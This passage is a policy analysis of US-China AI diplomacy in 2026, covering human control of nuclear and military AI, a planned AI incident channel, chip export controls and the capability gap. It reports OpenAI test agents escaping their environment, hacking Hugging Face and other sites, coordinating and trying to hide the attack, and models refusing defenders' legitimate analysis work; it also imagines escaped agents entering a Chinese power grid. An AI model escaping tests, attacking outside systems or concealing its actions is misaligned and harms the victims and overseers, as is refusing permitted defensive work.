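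The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the same problem about the Lima statement. A president would still make the decision, but AI in sensors and intelligence systems, including those with no formal connection to nuclear weapons, may give the president false confidence in the information on screen.

### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

Neither promise was a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because neither required China or the United States to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or cancel a programme. An exploitative China would have agreed just as readily, so the Shenzhen meeting gave American officials no reason to trust China more. Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition" and the United States had to stay ahead. Seven weeks before the meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous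 Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

Keeping the nuclear promise also requires little sacrifice. A leader who lets a machine decide on nuclear war gives up his greatest power, and few leaders would want to. The main reason a leader might do so is the fear that a surprise attack will kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. So each country can expect the other to keep the Lima promise out of self-interest, even if they don't trust each other much.

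The Shenzhen promise is different because waiting for a human can lose a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. If only one side's drones wait 20 seconds for approval, that side will lose some of the fights that speed decides. Liao expects that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Each side would then be most tempted to drop human control during a war, when it would also have the most reason to suspect that the other already had.

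### The summits on military AI

Governments have tried to write broader rules at a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, as The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports.

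The A Coruña declaration was not binding either, but its 20 principles were more specific. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. They also supported sharing information about how each country oversees such weapons, "where consistent with national security". Even with that exception, shared information would have given rivals a little to check. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

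The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only ones observing them. The American and Chinese absence does not show that either country rejected human control. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, which made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. And China had stayed out of the Seoul document only two months before it accepted the nuclear statement in Lima. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its mind, he said only that there had been no such agreement a year earlier and now there was.

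### Whether an uncheckable promise helps

Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". Later negotiators can begin from a sentence both governments have already published and argue about what it covers, such as whether it applies to AI that warns of an incoming attack. A promise can also guide a country's own officers even if no rival can check it. A colonel who objects to a fully automatic weapon can cite the president's promise, and lawyers can write it into the rules for using force.

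Domestic law would strengthen that guidance. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, legislators and journalists could look for breaches that Chinese intelligence might miss. CNN learned about the Chinese ship from people inside the system, and China could read the story. The United States can expect much less such help from the Chinese press, so American compliance would be easier to judge than Chinese compliance.

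These arguments fit Lima better than Shenzhen. The Shenzhen meeting produced no text for negotiators to build on, and a Chinese officer who read Xinhua's report of it would not have learned of any new limit on military AI.

The case against such promises is that they appear to show trust without requiring or producing any. Bessent presented the understanding as a main achievement of Trump's trip to Asia, although it stopped no military programme on either side. There is little sign that the Lima statement had changed minds in the meantime. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, published more than a year after Lima, American commanders insisted that AI would only support the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to a caption in the same article, China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans. One caption is weak evidence of what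 American officers believe, but a promise that created trust should make such claims rarer.

A vague promise could increase suspicion. If a Chinese drone killed American sailors, Washington might accuse Beijing of having let a machine decide. Beijing could not disprove the charge without opening its systems to inspection, and it might prefer to remain under suspicion. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on written definitions and telling each other which kinds of weapons may fire without approval. Defensive guns on warships already can, because an incoming missile leaves no time to ask for it. Such a list would be hard to verify, but it would give commanders some idea of which machines might shoot first.

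### The military crisis memorandum

A communication line is easier to test, because a caller knows whether anyone answered. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since. Moscow and Washington kept their hotline open through much worse crises.

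The US and Chinese governments agreed at the Washington summit of September 2026 to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials from both defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the Pentagon said they had agreed that practical steps to reduce risk were important.

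By 16 November, China and the United States still had no agreed text. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, attributes the delay to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about how much the memorandum should cover. China had proposed it and was keen to finish it. The existing arrangements deal with accidents such as collisions at sea or in the air. Experts cited in the summary consider them inadequate for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan, when an officer given a recommendation by a machine would most need to ask the other side what it was doing.

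## The US–China AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

The military memorandum would help the two defence ministries talk, but an AI accident may begin during a company's test. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents. The agreement came out of official talks that had started in 2024 and then lapsed for two years.

### Geneva, Beijing and New York

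American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Beijing seemed to value the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. After complaints about Chinese misuse of AI and about American chip limits, the meeting ended without a joint statement or project.

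*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, criticizes Beijing for sending diplomats when the subject required engineers. Chinese technical ministries did take part in Geneva, so the criticism is fairer about who led the delegation than about who attended.

AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to the Lima promise on nuclear weapons six months later. After Lima, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Officials had no joint work from Geneva to continue, and the Trump administration, which replaced Biden's in January 2025, was lukewarm about safety talks and dealt with China mainly over chips.

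The next opportunity for talks came when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, though the White House had not yet formally announced one. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Bessent was keener and wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said that China was substantially behind.

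Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that closed the capability gap might make Washington less willing to talk.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation as groundless, but He Lifeng still came to New York for the meeting.

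### Two versions of one agreement

On 24 September, hours before he stood beside Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts such statements with Bessent's proposal in New York. The proposal prevailed, and the White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September. China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both.

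| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **The dialogue** | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Its purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
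| **The channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together, which they do not seem to have done for the later promise on military AI. The most visible difference is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both countries had agreed to call it SI. The Chinese government continued to call it AI. The name matters little, but the channel would have trouble working if the governments disagreed in the same way about the word "incident", which neither defined.

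### Shenzhen, and what is left for Miami

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next exchange to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, as well as a direct line for serious incidents. VOA noted that he did not say whether the line was operational.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* uses weaker terms than the September texts, saying that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism and that its scope and operation remained unclear. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Apart from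 Bessent's account of the military promise, the November exchange produced no result that outsiders could examine.

The two governments had committed to the channel, but by early December neither had announced that it was working, and there was no public record of a message sent through it.

The presidents' next chance to finish it is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. According to a Russian report, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), Trump told Fox News that Xi would come. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government has published a plan for AI at the summit, and the presidents will have other issues to deal with. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and new American chip restrictions have angered Beijing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that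 the military memorandum is still moving slowly.

### What a working channel needs

The governments first need to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it means "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" The answer determines who has to report. Suppose someone in Brazil runs Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on local servers, and it damages an American hospital's computers. If the developer's home country must report, China has to report an event that neither it nor Moonshot AI may ever hear about. If the country where the model is running must report, neither China nor the United States has to report anything. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety China summarizes, supports exchanging incident reports but warns that China would not accept a framework "defined unilaterally by the US", so the two governments would have to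 write the definition together.

Washington and Beijing also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Security researchers say that OpenAI's agents hit more than two dozen websites in raids the company had not acknowledged, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Chinese officers might stop reading the messages carefully if Washington reported every such intrusion, but a warning sent only after serious damage would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

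A channel for AI incidents needs someone on duty at all hours who can reach both the president's staff and the right engineers. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington and Moscow agreed to create these centers in 1987, and they exchange short formatted notices around the clock. But their staff pass on news of what their own governments have done, whereas news of an AI accident has to come from a company. American companies share their models with the government voluntarily, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that an AI version would be pointless without regulation of the companies. That holds for warnings, but it may be too strong overall, since Beijing could still use the channel to ask about something Chinese defenders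 had found.

A time limit for reporting incidents needs a starting point. A 24-hour limit that runs from the start of an incident is useless if nobody notices the incident for three days. If the limit runs from discovery instead, companies have less reason to look for incidents promptly. The governments could set the deadline from discovery and also legally require companies to monitor their agents.

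Finally, the receiver has to know what questions it may ask. If it can't ask any, it has to rely on the sender's word. At a minimum, it would want to know whether the AI system is still running, who can stop it and which computers it has reached. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a joint review after each incident and routine exchanges between incidents, with technical officials and industry representatives taking part. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea.

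The public knows a little about the threshold for reporting an incident but nothing about the other details. Bessent spoke in New York of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents. The governments have published no definition, contact points, deadline or list of permitted questions. They may have settled some of these privately, but companies can't follow a reporting rule they haven't seen.

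Even a well-designed crisis line fails if nobody answers. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) counts two publicly known crisis lines between the countries: a hotline between the capitals from 1998 and a military link from 2008. Their record is poor. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China also ignored crisis lines when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023. But in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used the military link to tell them that none was coming.

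### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, AI agents left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts more than two million AI models. Rogoff writes in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that the breach went undetected for days, though it did no serious harm. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, according to The Stack, and OpenAI published its statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

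The early accounts left out a great deal. Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July that OpenAI had still named only two of the models involved. In late August, independent researchers brought in by OpenAI revealed in a report that the operation was much larger, and that the agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. The Nation puts the number of agents at about 1,200, while Lim and Kok give 700.

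If the channel had existed in July, Washington probably would not have had to use it. The intrusion fits most definitions of an AI incident, but both companies were American and no vital service failed, so it could easily have fallen below a national security threshold. If Washington had still sent a notice on the day of OpenAI's statement, it would have understated the attack and had to send a correction five weeks later.

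Hugging Face's defenders first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The defenders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model on its own computers also kept the attack data inside the company.

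Hugging Face could use Z.ai's model without asking anyone or sending Z.ai any files, because Z.ai had already released it. Xiao thinks this episode shows the importance of international cooperation when AI fails unexpectedly, but nobody in China had to cooperate. The episode is better evidence that one ecosystem can rely on another's products without trusting it much.

### If the agents had entered a Chinese power grid

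In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times quotes him as finding it unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Part of his scenario has already happened, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked an Australian government data portal. But Australia is an American ally and had good reason to believe the hack was an accident.

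Suppose instead that escaped American agents enter the control network of a Chinese electricity company, and that the company notices within an hour. Beijing would know that an intruder was inside and working faster than a human team could. It might also see traffic from American servers. This evidence would fit agents that had escaped from a test, a criminal using an American model, or a US military operation. Washington and the agents' developer might know nothing about the intrusion.

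By the third hour Beijing has to decide whether to ask Washington about the intrusion. If it is deliberate, asking would reveal to the attacker that China has found it. Chinese officials might prefer to disconnect the affected equipment first and call later. They would lose less by asking if such questions were routine. Washington and Moscow agreed on coded alerts for their hotline in advance to make them so.

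Suppose the question reaches Washington in the fourth hour. The American duty officer has to ask every large developer whether it has lost control of any agents. She also has to ask the military and the intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs, and they may not tell her. Her most honest answer is that the government does not know yet. If she sends a quick denial and a company admits six hours later that the agents are its own, Beijing will have caught Washington in a false statement on the first day.

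At the tenth hour, a developer admits responsibility. Washington can now name the company, describe the test and announce when the agents will stop. If they stop on time, Beijing has confirmed that the Americans control them. It still doesn't know whether the agents entered by accident, because a deliberate attacker could also stop them on time.

A list of every computer the agents had reached would be more persuasive. Chinese defenders could compare it with their own records, much as Kosygin asked his ships' crews about American planes in 1967. If it also included computers where the defenders had found nothing, Washington would be giving up hidden access that a real attacker would want to keep, which would make the list a costly signal in Kydd's sense.

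As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington would deny an attack 95 per cent of the time after an accident and 90 per cent of the time after an attack, so a denial raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 51 per cent. If Washington would hand over a full list after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, receiving the list as well raises the estimate to 81 per cent. A more suspicious Beijing that started at 20 per cent would reach only 51 per cent after the same messages, so the channel can work without much trust, but less well.

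On the second day Beijing would probably ask for the agents' complete logs, and perhaps for access to the model. Chinese hackers could learn from both, so Washington would want to refuse, and Beijing might take the refusal as a sign of guilt. The American account would also keep changing if the investigation went as it did in July, and a suspicious reader would see each correction as evidence that the earlier account was a cover story. The sender should therefore state plainly in the first message what it has not yet established.

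Several American companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have admitted that their agents hacked outsiders. These earlier accidents would help Washington's case, but a government that had ordered an attack could also use them as an excuse.

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's Washington bureau chief, doubts that such incidents are so dangerous. In a comment quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, he argues that the United States is unlikely to blame China wrongly for a non-state cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that retaliation tends to stay limited anyway. His first point does not fit LaRoche's case well, because the agents really would be American and Beijing would be uncertain about intent. His second point is stronger, and suggests most incidents of this kind would end in protests or a limited cyberattack in return. Al-Sayed worries about the exceptions.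 Some military networks carry both ordinary and nuclear communications, and the 2022 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. A channel that helped only in those rare cases could still be worth its small cost.

### A first step, or risk management

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, proposes a working group that would begin with easy exchanges of information and build up to technical and political cooperation. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to go further and cover the speed of AI development. Amodei suggested a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council in the week of the Washington summit. According to Roytburg, he would start with small agreements that every country could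 accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead begun with alerts, the last step in his sequence.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua University, expects less. He told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism does not require "strategic mutual trust" and amounts only to an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, calls it an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but asks whether the governments will use it well and expects it to do little to reduce competition. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says the substance will come only after the two sides have built some trust. He later suggested that trust would be easier to build in farm trade.

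R Street wants the talks to continue without leading to limits on AI development, and it cites two historical warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. R Street argues that the countries that kept their word ended up at a disadvantage in both cases, and that compliance would be even harder to verify for AI. This is a serious argument against limits on AI development, but not against an incident channel, which would not restrict development. R Street also praises the Moscow hotline and supports crisis channels with China.

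The channel could produce some trust if either government used it to report something embarrassing. Routine notices wouldn't mean much, because a government risks little by sending them. A Chinese warning that a Chinese company had lost control of its agents would give Washington evidence that Beijing sometimes puts joint safety above secrecy. One such warning wouldn't prove much, because Beijing might send it only when it expected the Americans to find out anyway. Several early warnings that later proved accurate would be harder to explain that way.

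Neither government can build such a record if the channel closes whenever relations worsen. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model stopped after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as did the military hotline. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two governments could promise in writing to keep the AI channel open when other contacts stop, but the texts they published in September don't include that promise.

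## Chip export controls and the attempt to keep a lead

The United States uses export controls on chips to slow China's AI development. This manages the gap by preserving it, because the further behind China stays, the less the United States has to fear from it, whatever China intends. The controls don't depend on China's consent or on trusting China, but they do require American officials to know where chips go and who uses them. Several of the changes since 2022 have closed routes by which China could still get chips under an earlier version of the rules.

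### Why chips limit AI development

To train a large model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters while it processes trillions of words. For the most advanced models, this takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months. The chips need fast processors, fast connections to one another and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A company with a tenth as many chips as its rival can still train one good model using methods others have tested, but it will have few chips left for trying new methods or serving customers.

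### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS responded a year later by replacing the connection test with one based on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had plenty of memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

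The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but agreed to allow them again that summer. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* reported a deal under which Nvidia would get export licences and the US government would get 15 per cent of the chip's Chinese sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25 per cent. American rules calculate a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The deals also blurred the purpose of the controls, because giving the US government a share of the revenue does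 not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally buy. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to China.

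BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H200s. A training run that uses 100,000 of these chips for three months would take 33 years on 750, so the limit allows ordinary business use but not the training of a leading model. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

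BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Yet it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A Chinese company that relied on the old advice has good reason to doubt future American guidance.

The rule also came at an awkward time. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates it to 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS said it had acted at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary, Bessent, had proposed the incident channel in September. A week before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned during a board investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted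 him. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign of harm to its secrets or to national security.

### China's countermoves

China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of cars, drones and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and foreign manufacturers soon ran short of magnets. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the US had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to China to restart shipments of Chinese materials.

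The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, a move China's commerce ministry called "extremely egregious" (Reuters, *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*). China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, each side suspended its new measure for a year (on the American suspension, Swanson (2025), *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The two governments could do this without trusting each other because each had just seen how the other could damage its industries. But Beijing also learned that it could loosen American chip controls by holding back minerals.

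China has also turned down chips it could have bought. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies not to buy a different Nvidia chip designed for China. Chinese companies have also ordered few H200s. Washington had already cut off the H20 once, which gave Beijing reason to avoid depending on Nvidia again. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

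Huawei cannot replace Nvidia soon. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Huawei's total output of computing power would rise from roughly half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to one per cent in 2028.

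Chinese chips also come with unreliable, badly documented software, and SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. Still, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train them. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American limits (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). By January 2026 other Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

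### How far behind is China?

Trump has said that the United States is at least a year ahead. Measurements of the capability gap range from near parity to more than two years. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

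| What is compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, spring 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site and the world's largest data centre | Calculated from Epoch AI | About 27 months |

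Some of the disagreement about the lag comes from how it is calculated. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, new models appear at intervals and rarely match an older model's score exactly. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in June. If a Chinese model scores 105 in September, the lag is eight months measured from the January model, which it beats, or three months measured from the June model, which still beats it. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of five and a half months.

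Epoch AI also measures the gap by public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

Measures based on user votes show the smallest gaps. Stanford HAI (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449. A 54-point difference means voters would prefer the American answer about 58 per cent of the time. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's findings as near parity. But many everyday questions don't need the best model, so these votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks.

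The gap is largest in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. In November Epoch AI put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The world's largest site had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, 27 months earlier, and the table uses this figure as the gap. Comparing single sites somewhat exaggerates the American advantage, because Chinese developers can also use other data centres and, at least until November, could freely rent computing power abroad.

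A 14-fold difference in capacity can produce a lag of only seven months because each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch AI measures.

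CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls meant to protect the US lead, so Chinese readers may suspect that its eight-month estimate of that lead is biased. However, the estimate is close to Epoch AI's independent figure.

### The reception of Kimi K3

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, on 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day led a public ranking for website coding. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes the doubts about export controls that followed. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the release "concerning" and blamed American regulation. Shen's *Why China's open-weight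 AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reports that analysts think the gap could narrow to weeks.

Moonshot AI said that its own model, K3, was behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI confirmed this for hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, and did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 (ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*).

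In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the model at least four months behind, guessed six, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If he is right, K3 mainly shocked people who had thought the controls were holding China further back. In October, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

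The controls may also have affected how Chinese companies release their models. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks Beijing allows open-weight releases mostly because it underestimates the risks, but partly because Chinese companies lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. If Ball is right about the chips, the controls slow Chinese AI but make it harder to contain.

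### The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Amodei published the best-known version of this argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He argues for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. With current models, he argues, even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

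But Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will pass them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that those projects would take the risks American companies avoid and could "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore wants to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access, and protect American models from theft. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he expects such measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

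The lead is currently too short for this plan. It is seven months, or nine with ChinaTalk's correction, and Amodei wants a year or two. Either the controls have to widen the lead first, or slowing down has to shrink it less than one might expect. The second possibility has some support. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American advances to learn from. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having nine times as much computing power, which would remain if research slowed.

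There is less evidence that the United States would use its lead for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. However, Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the first essay appeared. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, recommended keeping "as large of a lead as possible". A government that took this literally would never consider its lead large enough to give some of it up for safety.

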